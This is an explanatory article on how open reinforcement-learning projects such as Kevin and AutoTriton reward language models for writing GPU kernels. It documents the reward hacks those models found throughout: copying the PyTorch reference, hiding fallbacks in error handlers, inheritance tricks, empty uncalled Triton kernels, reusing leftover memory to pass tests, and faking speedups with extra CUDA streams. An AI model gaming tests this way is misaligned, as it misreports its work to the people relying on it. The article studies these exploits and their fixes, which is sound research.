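# Reward formulas in open GPU-kernel reinforcement-learning projects and the exploits each invited

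## How kernel-writing models are trained and scored

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), where thousands of threads carry out the same instructions on different data. A neural network's operations, such as matrix multiplication and convolution, all run as kernels, so faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and use. Writing them takes specialist knowledge because the programmer has to divide the work among the threads, decide which data to keep in the chip's small, fast memories, and merge ("fuse") neighbouring operations to avoid writing intermediate results to main memory and reading them back.

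In CUDA, Nvidia's low-level language for writing kernels, the programmer specifies what each thread does. Triton is a newer, Python-like language that works on blocks of data and leaves much of the thread-level detail to its compiler. Most people who build neural networks instead use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels that experts have already tuned. A newly written kernel has to outperform these tuned kernels.

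Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to teach language models to write kernels. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. Kernels look like a good fit for this method. There is little human-written kernel code to imitate; *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that CUDA made up 0.073% of one popular code collection. A program can also automatically check whether a kernel gives the right output and measure how long it takes. But the reward comes from a formula, and models repeatedly scored well without writing a useful kernel. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

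### The KernelBench task

Most of these projects train or test their models on KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks built by Ouyang and colleagues. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that can be fused, and Level 3 has 50 whole models, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

Each task consists of a piece of PyTorch code, called the reference, and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed size. One task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, which takes a single line of PyTorch. The language model must return a replacement that accepts the same inputs and gives the same outputs. Ouyang and colleagues' sample answer contains a CUDA kernel and the code that connects it to PyTorch. The kernel assigns one thread to each of the 65,536 entries of the result, and each thread adds up its 131,072 products one after another.

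KernelBench's instructions let the model replace some operations with custom kernels and leave the others to PyTorch. This is reasonable in a benchmark, since an engineer would often do the same, but it caused problems in training because a model can leave all the real computation to PyTorch (a "fallback") and still submit working code. Several training projects therefore forbid leaving operations to PyTorch.

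KernelBench grades an answer by running it and the reference on five random inputs and comparing the outputs. To check whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. The 50 kernels that passed five tests also passed all 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. Five inputs are therefore enough to catch an ordinary bug, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that they are enough for kernels from a model trained for weeks against this same test.

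If the outputs match, timing begins with three warm-up runs, followed by 100 measured runs whose times are averaged. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time, so a kernel that takes 1 millisecond where PyTorch takes 2 has a speedup of 2×. A speedup below 1× means the kernel is slower than the code it replaces.

KernelBench combines correctness and speed in a measure called fast_p, the share of tasks whose kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. For example, a model given four tasks might produce one wrong kernel and three correct ones with speedups of 0.8×, 1.1× and 2.5×. Its fast_0, which is the share of correct kernels, would be 75%. Its fast_1 would be 50% and its fast_2 would be 25%.

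A speedup means little without a named baseline, because it depends on how PyTorch runs the reference. In eager mode, the default, PyTorch executes one operation after another. With torch.compile, a compiler optimizes the computation as a whole and fuses operations where it can. KernelBench excludes compile time from the measurement, so torch.compile is usually the harder baseline. On Level 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat eager mode on 7% of tasks and torch.compile on only 2%. On Level 1, torch.compile is the easier baseline, because compiled code adds a small overhead that matters more when the operation itself is short. DeepSeek R1 beat eager mode on 12% of tasks at that level and torch.compile on 38%.

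When the benchmark came out in February 2025, the best models beat eager mode on fewer than 20% of the tasks. About a year later, *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) reported a trained model that beat torch.compile on 96.8% of them.

### One step of GRPO

Most of the projects train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. One step on one task goes as follows. The model reads the PyTorch reference and writes 16 separate answers, the number that Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used for their CUDA model. The evaluation program compiles, tests and times each answer and returns 16 rewards. The trainer subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

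advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change any single token's probability. The model therefore learns from how an answer's reward compares with 15 others, not from the reward alone.

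The division by the standard deviation has a consequence that matters for nearly every exploit. Suppose that one attempt earns some positive reward r and the other 15 earn zero. Then:

- mean = r/16
- variance = [(15r/16)² + 15 × (r/16)²] / 16 = 15r²/256
- standard deviation = √15 × r/16
- advantage of the rewarded attempt = (15r/16) / (√15 × r/16) = √15 ≈ 3.87

The r cancels, so rewards of 0.1 and 10 produce the same advantage, and each of the 15 failures gets −1/√15, about −0.26. (Software that divides by 15 instead of 16 when it computes the variance gives the successful attempt an advantage of 3.75, whatever the size of r.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out the algebra for right-or-wrong rewards. By the same algebra, if k attempts out of G earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, each rewarded attempt has an advantage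 of √((G − k)/k).

Some groups of 16, worked through:

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1, fifteen at 0 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | 3.87 |
| One at 10, fifteen at 0 | 0.625 | 2.42 | 3.87 |
| Eight at 1, eight at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 each |
| One at 1, one at 5, fourteen at 0 | 0.375 | 1.218 | 0.51 and 3.80 |
| Sixteen at 1 | 1 | 0 | none, no learning |

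A hack that is the only rewarded attempt in its group gets the same advantage as an excellent kernel that is the only rewarded attempt in another group. If a hack with a reward of 1 shares its group with an honest kernel with a reward of 5, the hack's advantage drops from 3.87 to 0.51 but stays positive.

The weaker the model, the more often a hack is the only rewarded attempt in its group. A model that writes a working kernel once in a hundred tries will produce none in about 85% of groups of 16 (0.99^16, if the attempts are independent). In any of those groups, a single hack receives the full √15. A model that succeeds half the time will almost never produce a group without a working kernel. This fits the experience of Baronio and colleagues, who found that their small early models hacked frequently and blamed the normalization for reinforcing those hacks disproportionately.

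The √15 result does not apply to every project. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and skips the division, so training reinforces a lone success more strongly when its reward is higher. CUDA Agent uses PPO, an older method in which a second network, called a critic, estimates the expected reward, instead of comparing attempts within a group.

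### From measurements to a single number

The reward formulas draw on four kinds of term. A format term depends on the text of the answer, for example on whether it contains a Triton kernel. A compilation term rewards code that compiles, a correctness term rewards outputs that match the reference, and a speedup term rewards faster code, often up to a cap. The terms get harder to earn in that order, since almost any model can learn to produce the right format but very few kernels beat PyTorch.

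A reward formula can add its terms or multiply them. If a formula adds 0.1 for format, 0.2 for compiling, 0.3 for correctness and then the speedup, correctly formatted code that compiles but returns wrong results still earns 0.3 from the first two terms. Multiplying the whole sum by a correctness check that is either 1 or 0 reduces that reward to zero. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies throughout: a kernel can count as correct only if it compiles, its speedup is zero unless it is correct, and a separate check that the answer is a real Triton kernel multiplies everything. *AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to its limit, with a reward of 1 if the code passes both the Triton check and the tests, and 0 otherwise.

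There is still a good reason to add the reward terms together. The model learns nothing from a group in which all 16 attempts earn zero, and with a weak model and an all-or-nothing reward, most groups look like that. This is why *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project for AMD's chips, gives credit for compiling. But GRPO magnifies small credits. If one attempt compiles and 15 don't, the one that compiles has an advantage of √15 even if the credit is only 0.01. Reducing the weight of an easy term has no effect in such a group, and helps only when some attempts also earn the harder terms.

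Mixed reward formulas are common. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a score that gives partial credit for the share of tests passed but rewards speed only when every test passes. A fully correct kernel with no speedup scores 0.90 out of a maximum of 1.30, so most of the reward is available without any gain in speed.

These projects are "open" in the limited sense that each has published how it turns an attempt into a reward. An outsider can therefore recompute the reward in every case, but only a few projects released enough to rerun the training. Dr. Kernel released its evaluation environment, training code, models and data. AMDKernelVault released its data and code, and CUDA Agent released its 6,000 training tasks. AutoTriton announced a release of its model and code, and the Dr. Kernel team later tested the released model. TritonRL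 only promised to release its code and datasets.

### Three ways to exploit a formula

A model can exploit a sensible reward term by falsifying the measurement that goes into it. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes kernels that distorted the timer by opening additional CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work for the GPU. The evaluation reported an 18× speedup for a computation that ran no faster. Correctness tests can be wrong in the same way. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench's original test procedure could give a generated kernel the same memory where the reference had just left the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output then passed, because the rest was already there.

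A model can also satisfy a reward term without serving its purpose, even when the term is measured accurately. For example, a rule that requires a Triton kernel in the answer is meant to make the model use one, but the rule only checks the text. Liu and colleagues show an answer that satisfies this rule with a Triton kernel for layer normalization, a standard neural-network operation, although the program never calls the kernel.

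Finally, a model can earn the easy part of a reward and neglect the harder part. When Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding successful compilation, their model drifted towards kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct, even though the timer and tests worked properly. A milder version occurs even when compilation earns no reward. The model writes a real kernel for a trivial addition, leaves the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch, and receives the correctness reward with a speedup of about 1×. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization, though it is arguably not cheating, given what KernelBench's instructions permit.

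Each exploit needs a different repair. Multiplying the reward by correctness stops rewarding code that merely compiles, but it doesn't remove the false speedup from extra streams when the output is correct. Fixing that requires a better timer. Catching a kernel that never runs requires checking which kernels the GPU executed, and even that check will pass the trivial addition.

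## Kevin: a correctness bonus plus uncapped speedup

Kevin (short for "Kernel Devin") is a 32-billion-parameter language model that writes CUDA kernels. Baronio and colleagues trained it at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. They announced it in May 2025 in *Show HN* (2025), a post on the forum Hacker News, as the first open-source model they knew of that had learned CUDA through reinforcement learning. Its reward formula has two terms:

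- correct kernel: score = 0.3 + speedup over PyTorch
- anything else: score = 0

The evaluation program checks the answer's format and looks for known hacks before it tests a kernel. A correct kernel scores 0.8 if it takes twice as long as PyTorch and 1.3 if it matches PyTorch's speed. The speedup has no cap, so a correct kernel that runs ten times as fast as PyTorch scores 10.3.

### Weighing correctness against speed

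The 0.3 bonus matters most for code that is correct but slow. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, one kernel runs at 2×, another at 0.1×, and the other 14 fail. If the reward were the speedup alone, the slow kernel's 0.1 would fall just below the group mean of 0.13. GRPO would give it an advantage of −0.06, so training would discourage a correct answer. With the bonus, the slow kernel scores 0.4 against a mean of 0.17, and its advantage rises to +0.41. In a group with only one correct kernel, the bonus has no effect because a lone success gets an advantage of √15 whatever its score.

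But every correct kernel collects the bonus, so a larger one favours playing safe. Take a model that can choose between a cautious kernel, which matches PyTorch and works 80% of the time, and an ambitious one, which runs at 2× and works 40% of the time. Their average scores depend on the bonus:

| Bonus | Cautious kernel | Ambitious kernel | Speedup at which the ambitious kernel draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
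| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.0× |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 2.3× |
| 1.0 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 3.0× |

(GRPO trains on normalized scores, so these averages are only a rough guide to what it reinforces.)

Baronio and colleagues tried all three bonuses in small single-turn runs, in which the model gets one attempt and no feedback. With a bonus of 1, the reward levelled off and then fell. The model concentrated on correct kernels and explored faster ones less. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. They concluded that correctness needs a small reward of its own.

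This is weak evidence for 0.3 in particular. The single-turn run that used 0.3 also levelled off, after 50 steps, for much the same reason as the run with a bonus of 1: the model tended to write safe kernels rather than risky fast ones. Adjusting the bonus can weaken that tendency but can't remove it, because a model with only one attempt gets no reward when a risky kernel fails.

The missing cap also allows one outlier to give correct kernels a negative advantage. Consider a group with eight correct kernels that run at PyTorch's speed, seven failures and one kernel that appears to run at 18×. The outlier's score of 18.3 raises the group's mean to 1.79, above the 1.3 that each of the eight correct kernels earned, so all eight get a negative advantage. If the 18× is real, this is tolerable because training also reinforces an exceptional kernel. If it comes from a timing error, training reinforces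 the error and discourages the eight correct kernels.

### Credit for compiling and a penalty for length

Many of the single-turn model's failed kernels were nearly right, often needing only one syntax or compilation fix, but they scored zero, the same as nonsense. Baronio and colleagues tried giving partial credit for code that compiled or ran, but the model began to produce kernels that compiled without being correct.

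The Kevin paper doesn't report how large the credit for compiling was, but normalization would have magnified even a tiny credit in any group without a correct kernel. Simple code compiles more reliably than a complex kernel, so the credit probably encouraged the model to write code that did very little.

A length penalty failed faster. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which takes a lot of compute, and the team hoped to make Kevin's shorter. They tested a penalty from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 14-billion-parameter model. Within 10 training steps the model had stopped writing any reasoning, because being brief is much easier to learn than writing CUDA, and its reward collapsed.

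### Passing credit back across turns

Kevin's final training run dealt with the near misses differently, by letting the model fix them. For each task, the model started 16 separate trajectories of four turns each. In every turn it wrote a complete kernel, and the evaluation program returned an error message or, if the kernel was correct, its speedup. The next turn's prompt contained the earlier kernels, their results, and the model's short summaries of its earlier chains of thought. It left out the full chains of thought, which would soon fill 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.

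Each turn is a separate training sample, so each needs its own reward. Baronio and colleagues first considered two simple rules. The first rewards each turn with its own score, so a broken draft earns nothing even if it leads directly to an excellent kernel. The second gives every turn the best score in the trajectory, so a useless turn earns as much as the one that made the breakthrough. Rewarding only the last kernel would be even worse, because the model often breaks a working kernel when it tries a more aggressive optimization.

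They settled on a discounted sum. A turn receives its own score, plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, plus 0.4² = 0.16 times the score after that, and so on:

reward of turn t = score(t) + γ × score(t+1) + γ² × score(t+2) + …, with γ = 0.4

If a trajectory's first kernel doesn't compile, its second is correct at 0.8× and its third is correct at 2×, the scores are 0, 1.1 and 2.3. The third turn's reward is 2.3, the second's is 1.1 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 2.02, and the first's is 0 + 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.81. The broken draft earns credit only because working kernels followed it, whereas a draft can earn compile credit even if no working kernel follows.

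The team also tested a larger γ and a variant that takes the largest discounted score instead of the sum. For the same three turns, the rules give:

| Rule | Turn 1 (broken) | Turn 2 (0.8×) | Turn 3 (2×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Best score in the trajectory | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.81 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 2.35 | 2.94 | 2.30 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
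| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 1.47 | 1.84 | 2.30 |

With the sum and γ = 0.8, the broken draft earns slightly more than the kernel that runs at 2×, which seems too generous. In the experiments, the sum with γ = 0.4 did best, at least when the trained model had eight turns. It started behind on the first turn but improved the most from turn to turn. With fewer turns, the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better, so the choice of rule depends on how many turns the model will get in use.

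Early turns have more later scores to add to their sum, so a kernel's reward depends on when the model writes it. If all four turns produce a correct kernel as fast as PyTorch, the first gets 2.11 and the last gets 1.3, and the trainer normalizes all 64 samples for the task together. The sum also rewards turns that come before a hack. If the model copied the reference in the second turn and scored 1.3, the first turn's reward would rise by 0.52.

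Single-turn training had stalled, but the reward rose steadily throughout the multi-turn run. That run lasted only 40 steps. In longer runs, the model began to write repetitive nonsense, first in the final turn and then in earlier ones. Gradient clipping and a change to how the training loss handles answer length delayed this until about step 100.

### From copied references to half-written kernels

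Copying the PyTorch reference scores well under this formula. The copy is always correct and has a speedup of about 1×, so it scores about 1.3 every time. A kernel that doesn't copy the reference scores more only if it is faster than PyTorch, and a model attempting 2× speedups has to succeed 57% of the time to match the copy's average score.

The first experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and it found three ways to submit the reference. Baronio and colleagues illustrate them with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

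- The model called PyTorch's ReLU and wrote no kernel.
- It wrote a CUDA kernel inside an error handler. If the kernel failed, the program printed a message about the failure and ran PyTorch's ReLU.
- It wrote a CUDA version and then defined a second, empty class with the same name that inherited from the reference. Python uses the later definition, so the CUDA code never ran.

Cognition's president, Russell Kaplan, described the error handler and a similar class-name trick in a talk. According to ZenML's summary of the talk, *Building an Autonomous AI Software Engineer with Multi-Turn RL and Codebase Understanding* (2025), the error handler guaranteed a correct answer and left some chance of a faster one. This slightly overstates its reliability, because an error handler catches a kernel that crashes or doesn't compile, but a kernel that returns wrong numbers raises no error and would still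 fail the test. Even so, for a model whose kernels mostly crash, the error handler has a higher expected reward than plain copying.

The team responded with text checks. An answer now scored zero if it contained PyTorch's neural-network operations, Python's error-handling keywords ("try" and "except"), or "pass", the keyword that fills an otherwise empty class.

They also replaced the 7B model with QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The 7B model had failed to learn and wrote too few correct kernels to offset its hacks. QwQ-32B wrote correct kernels more often, but before training it found none for 44% of the evaluation tasks, even with 128 tries at each. On training tasks that hard, a hack would have been the only rewarded response in its group, so the checks were still necessary.

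QwQ-32B's next exploit was lazy optimization. On Level 2 tasks, it wrote a real CUDA kernel to fuse operations that take little compute, such as ReLU, and left the convolution to PyTorch. Such an answer scores about 1.3, or slightly more if the fusion saves time. The team responded by giving zero to any answer that used a PyTorch functional operator (a ready-made function such as convolution or ReLU).

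One exploit had to be fixed in the test program. When the reference runs first, it leaves the correct output in memory, and a generated kernel can pass by reusing it. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the lab behind the benchmark, lists the extreme case, a kernel that computes nothing. Kevin's evaluation program runs the generated kernel before the reference, so there is no correct output in memory for it to reuse.

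None of the exploits the team reports inflated the speedup, the one term without an upper limit. This is mildly reassuring, but the final run was short. It produced about 20,000 kernels, at 512 per step, and a longer run would have had more chances to produce one that exploited a timing error.

### What the ban on PyTorch operators costs

QwQ-32B's shortcut is often good engineering. Nvidia has spent years tuning its convolution and matrix-multiplication libraries, so the sensible plan for many Level 2 tasks is to keep the library call and fuse the lighter operations around it. Kevin's rule removes the "full flexibility to decide which operators to optimize" that Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to have. Kevin has to write its own convolution even where PyTorch's is better, and a correct hybrid of custom CUDA and library calls that runs at 1.3× scores zero, while a correct all-CUDA kernel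 at 0.3× scores 0.6.

This rule is defensible for training, because the aim was to teach a model to write CUDA and a text check can't distinguish a deliberate choice to keep the library's convolution from an attempt to avoid the work. But it means that Kevin's speedups are for programs written entirely in CUDA. A model that was also allowed to use library operations might produce faster programs even if the kernels it wrote were weaker.

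The keyword checks can also penalize legitimate code. A programmer might label two stages of a calculation "first pass" and "second pass" in the comments. If the check searches the raw text, as the description suggests, the word "pass" in those comments would reduce the reward to zero. The published description can't be quite literal, because under it any code containing PyTorch's neural-network module gets zero, yet the kernel that Baronio and colleagues present as Kevin's showpiece uses that module to store its weights. Their prompt allows this use, along with containers and initialization, so the working check presumably does too.

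The rules leave some gaps. An answer could avoid all the forbidden words and still use the matrix multiplication that PyTorch offers outside its neural-network module, or call Nvidia's cuBLAS library directly from the C++ code that connects a CUDA kernel to PyTorch. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's list of common hacks includes calling cuBLAS instead of writing CUDA, and writing a real kernel but never running it.

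In December 2025 Simon Guo, who worked on both Kevin and KernelBench, added similar checks to KernelBench. His *Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) flags PyTorch wrappers, error-handler fallbacks and the inheritance trick, but lets users choose whether to ban high-level PyTorch operations. It includes a warning that the list of patterns is incomplete and that static checks do not replace runtime checks.

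### Results

The team trained Kevin on 180 KernelBench tasks, 90 each from Levels 1 and 2. They enlarged the inputs of many tasks because the fixed time needed to launch a kernel makes up much of the measured time when inputs are small, which hides how good the kernel is.

The team evaluated the model on the 20 remaining tasks from those levels and 80 new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote the new tasks by combining one computationally heavy operation with two to five others. The team inspected each new task by hand and required a runtime above 0.1 milliseconds. None of the 100 tasks appeared in training, but they use the same kinds of operation as the training tasks, so they test new combinations more than new skills.

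Each model got 16 trajectories of eight turns per task, or 128 kernels, and only the best kernel counted. A task without a correct kernel counted as a 0× speedup in the average. The baseline was PyTorch's eager mode.

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Mean speedup | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Tasks at 1.5× or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53× | 23% | 10% |
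| QwQ-32B, single-turn training | 82% | 0.85× | 43% | 16% |
| Kevin (multi-turn training) | 82% | 1.10× | 43% | 20% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78× | 21% | 13% |

Training clearly worked, but the 1.10× speedup needs careful interpretation. Kevin beat PyTorch on fewer than half of the tasks, even with 128 tries at each. On average, the best kernel from a single trajectory was correct 46% of the time and had a speedup of 0.40×.

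The single-turn and multi-turn models solved the same share of tasks and beat PyTorch equally often. The gap between their speedups, 0.85× and 1.10×, therefore comes from how fast the best kernels were, and with 100 tasks a few very fast ones could account for much of it. Still, the multi-turn reward should produce such a gap, since a model that can return to a working kernel loses less by trying a riskier one that might be faster.

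Feedback at test time mattered as much as training. When each model wrote 128 independent kernels with no feedback, Kevin's mean speedup dropped to 0.65×, slightly below the single-turn model's 0.70×. With feedback, Kevin improved its kernel over several turns on one evaluation task, a three-dimensional convolution followed by three operations that need little computation. Its first kernel reached 1.06×, the second didn't compile and the third was slower, at 0.61×. The fourth reorganized the loops and reached 1.19×. In the seventh turn, Kevin made the size of the convolution window a compile-time constant, which let the compiler unroll the inner loops and raised the speedup to 1.93×. The eighth attempt was more ambitious but gave wrong results.

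Kevin's lead over o4-mini in mean speedup came from solving more than twice as many tasks. Dividing each model's mean speedup by its share of solved tasks gives the average on solved tasks alone, which is about 1.3× for Kevin and 2.1× for o4-mini. This doesn't prove that o4-mini writes faster kernels, because the two models solved different sets of tasks. Kevin had also trained under this set of rules, and o4-mini had not.

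ZenML's summary of the Cognition talk gives an earlier, higher figure of 91% correctness for Kevin on a subset of KernelBench. The 82% comes from the later set of 100 tasks, most of them new, so it is the better guide to how Kevin handles unfamiliar problems.

Cognition released the model's weights on Hugging Face as *Kevin-32B*, and Baronio and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026. Their paper includes the reward formula, the prompt and examples of the hacks, so readers can recompute a kernel's score from its test result and runtime.

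## AutoTriton: pass or fail, with a check for Triton code

AutoTriton is an 8-billion-parameter language model that writes Triton kernels. Li and colleagues, a group from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, published it in July 2025, two months after Kevin. Kevin's reward grows with a kernel's speed, but AutoTriton's ignores speed altogether:

- code that passes a Triton check and every test: reward = 1
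- anything else: reward = 0

The tests run the code and compare its outputs with PyTorch's, allowing a small numerical error. The Triton check is a linter, a program that inspects the text of the code without running it. It is meant to stop the model from earning the full reward by copying the reference. The paper doesn't list the linter's rules. As Liu and colleagues describe the key rule, code earns nothing if it lacks "@triton.jit", the marker a programmer writes on the line above a function to mark it as a Triton kernel.

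Li and colleagues trained AutoTriton in two stages, starting from Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, a reasoning model for programming. They first fine-tuned it to imitate 14,102 example answers. DeepSeek R1 wrote some of these. For others, torch.compile generated the Triton code, and a language model then made it readable and added an explanation. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which made one pass over 6,302 tasks and took about 32 hours on 16 GPUs. These tasks needed only PyTorch code to test against, so the team could include harder ones for which it had no Triton solution.

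### What ignoring speed changes

A false timing can't raise a kernel's reward under this formula. The group in the Kevin example has eight correct kernels at PyTorch's speed, seven failures and one kernel that appears to run at 18×. Under Kevin's formula, the outlier gives the eight ordinary kernels a negative advantage. Under AutoTriton's, all nine passing kernels score 1 and get the same advantage, √(7/9) or about 0.88, whether or not the 18× timing is correct.

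If the 18× is real, though, the model learns nothing from it. It also learns nothing from any group in which every attempt passes. Sixteen correct kernels with speedups from 0.2× to 5× all score 1, so GRPO makes no update. Training on a task therefore stops once the model is reliable enough to start optimizing for speed.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward equals the chance of passing, so the formula favours whichever approach is least likely to fail. Suppose the task is a convolution followed by a ReLU. A model might pass 30% of the time if it writes Triton for both, 80% if it writes Triton only for the ReLU, and 99% if it leaves everything to PyTorch but includes a kernel to satisfy the linter. (These pass rates are invented, but their order is realistic.) The model therefore gets a higher average reward the less Triton it writes. Kevin's formula, without its extra checks, would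 also favour the last option at first, but a full Triton kernel could overtake it with a speedup of about 4×. AutoTriton's formula doesn't reward speed, so a faster kernel can't make up for a lower pass rate.

### How much the Triton check helped

To test the linter, Li and colleagues trained a version of the model without it and counted the answers that lacked the @triton.jit marker. They used Level 1 of KernelBench, with 100 tasks, and TritonBench-T, a set of 166 tasks based on PyTorch functions.

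| Model | KernelBench Level 1 | TritonBench-T |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder, before any training on Triton | 10 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning without the check | 25 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with the check (AutoTriton) | 6 | 5 |

Fine-tuning had nearly eliminated answers without a kernel. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing the tests made them more common again, and on KernelBench the model gave more of them than it had before any training. This would make sense if PyTorch code passes the tests more reliably than Triton code. With the check for Triton code added, the counts stayed within one or two answers of where fine-tuning had left them, a difference too small to mean much.

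The experiment is less informative about whether the model wrote useful kernels. The rule requires a marker and the table counts answers without one, so any answer with a marker looks like a success. With the check, the number of Level 1 answers without a marker fell from 25 to 6. The 19 additional answers with markers may include both real Triton programs and PyTorch programs with a marker added. The paper doesn't count these separately, but Liu and colleagues later found hacks in about 10% of the released model's Level 1 answers.

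### Two exploits that pass the check

Li and colleagues acknowledge the gap and illustrate it with a task that performs a convolution, applies ReLU and adds a bias. They show two answers that satisfy the rule without serving its purpose.

In one, the model writes a real Triton kernel that fuses the ReLU and the bias addition, which saves a little time, but it leaves the convolution to PyTorch. This is lazy optimization, and AutoTriton's check evidently lacks Kevin's ban on PyTorch's ready-made functions. In their KernelBench prompt, Li and colleagues asked for a Triton implementation of the PyTorch code, but they also asked the model to optimize the architecture with custom kernels, and they didn't forbid PyTorch operations.

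The other answer is much harder to defend. It includes a function marked @triton.jit whose name suggests it performs the ReLU and the addition, but the function is empty and never called. The program passes the linter because it contains the marker, and it passes the tests and runs at PyTorch's speed because PyTorch does all three operations.

The paper describes such low-quality answers as highly prevalent among all the models it evaluated, but gives no numbers. They were probably common. When Woo and colleagues applied a stricter validity check, the share of Level 2 tasks that AutoTriton solved within ten tries fell from 94% to 1%.

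The empty kernel was most common when the team skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to Seed-Coder. The reward rose markedly in that run too, but Li and colleagues found that most of the answers used the uncalled kernel, so the reward curve alone would have given the false impression that the model was learning Triton. The linter was presumably active in this run, since without it a model has no reason to add an uncalled kernel.

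Fine-tuning probably helped by changing which answers the model tried. Before fine-tuning, Seed-Coder passed 11% of Level 2 tasks and under 4% of TritonBench-T, so a hack would often have been the only rewarded attempt in its group, and GRPO gives a lone success a very large advantage. Fine-tuning raised those pass rates to 27% and 35%, but a hack still earned as much as a real kernel. When both appear in the same group, both score 1 and get the same advantage, whereas a speed reward would at least favour the real kernel if it were faster than PyTorch. Under AutoTriton's formula, whether training reinforces real kernels more than hacks depends on how often the model produces each, and a model that has just imitated 14,102 Triton answers starts out producing more real kernels.

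### More passing kernels, but no more fast ones

AutoTriton did well by the standard of its own reward. With one attempt per task, it passed 36% of Level 1 tasks and 45% of Level 2 tasks, compared with 35% and 42% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 685 billion parameters, and 33% and 26% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These results don't include a check for fallbacks, so they measure the ability to pass tests more than the ability to write Triton.

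On KernelBench Level 2, the model's fast_1 rose from 8% before reinforcement learning to 17% after it, while fast_2 fell from 3% to 0%. One would expect this pattern from a formula that rewards safe, modest kernels as much as fast ones. But Level 2 has only 100 tasks, so the fall in fast_2 comes from three kernels. If three tasks crossed the fast_2 threshold by chance, in either direction with equal probability, all three would move in the same direction a quarter of the time.

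Pooling all the benchmarks gives a firmer answer. Li and colleagues also tested on TritonBench-G, which has 184 real kernels from GitHub and measures speed against existing Triton code instead of PyTorch. Converting their percentages into numbers of tasks gives:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passing, before → after | Faster than the baseline | More than twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench Level 1 | 100 | 29 → 36 | 10 → 10 | 4 → 6 |
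| KernelBench Level 2 | 100 | 27 → 45 | 8 → 17 | 3 → 0 |
| KernelBench Level 3 | 50 | 3 → 10 | 1 → 5 | 1 → 2 |
| TritonBench-T | 166 | 58 → 65 | 25 → 28 | 13 → 10 |
| TritonBench-G | 184 | 26 → 29 | 9 → 14 | 2 → 4 |
| All | 600 | 143 → 185 | 53 → 74 | 23 → 22 |

Reinforcement learning added 42 passing answers and 21 that beat the baseline, but the number of kernels at more than twice the baseline's speed didn't grow. Before reinforcement learning, 16% of passing answers were that fast. At that rate, the 42 additional answers would have included about seven such kernels. The newly solved tasks may have been harder to speed up, so this doesn't prove that the formula held the model back. The unchanged total does suggest that the Level 2 result overstates the loss, since very fast kernels became rarer on two benchmarks and more common on the other three.

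With ten attempts per task on Level 2, AutoTriton passed 88% of the tasks with a median speedup of 1.01×. DeepSeek-R1-0528, also writing Triton, passed 74% with a median speedup of 1.28×. AutoTriton's median, so close to 1×, is also what we would expect if many of its answers left the time-consuming operations to PyTorch.

Kevin passed 86% of the same tasks with a median speedup of 1.24×. Li and colleagues attribute Kevin's lead to the differences between CUDA and Triton, its larger size and its training on KernelBench tasks. Those are all good reasons, and so are Kevin's speed reward and its ban on PyTorch functions.

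### Would a runtime reward have helped?

Li and colleagues say their main limitation is that they do not reward performance. They suggest that a reward based on runtime might remedy the low-quality answers, and leave it to future work.

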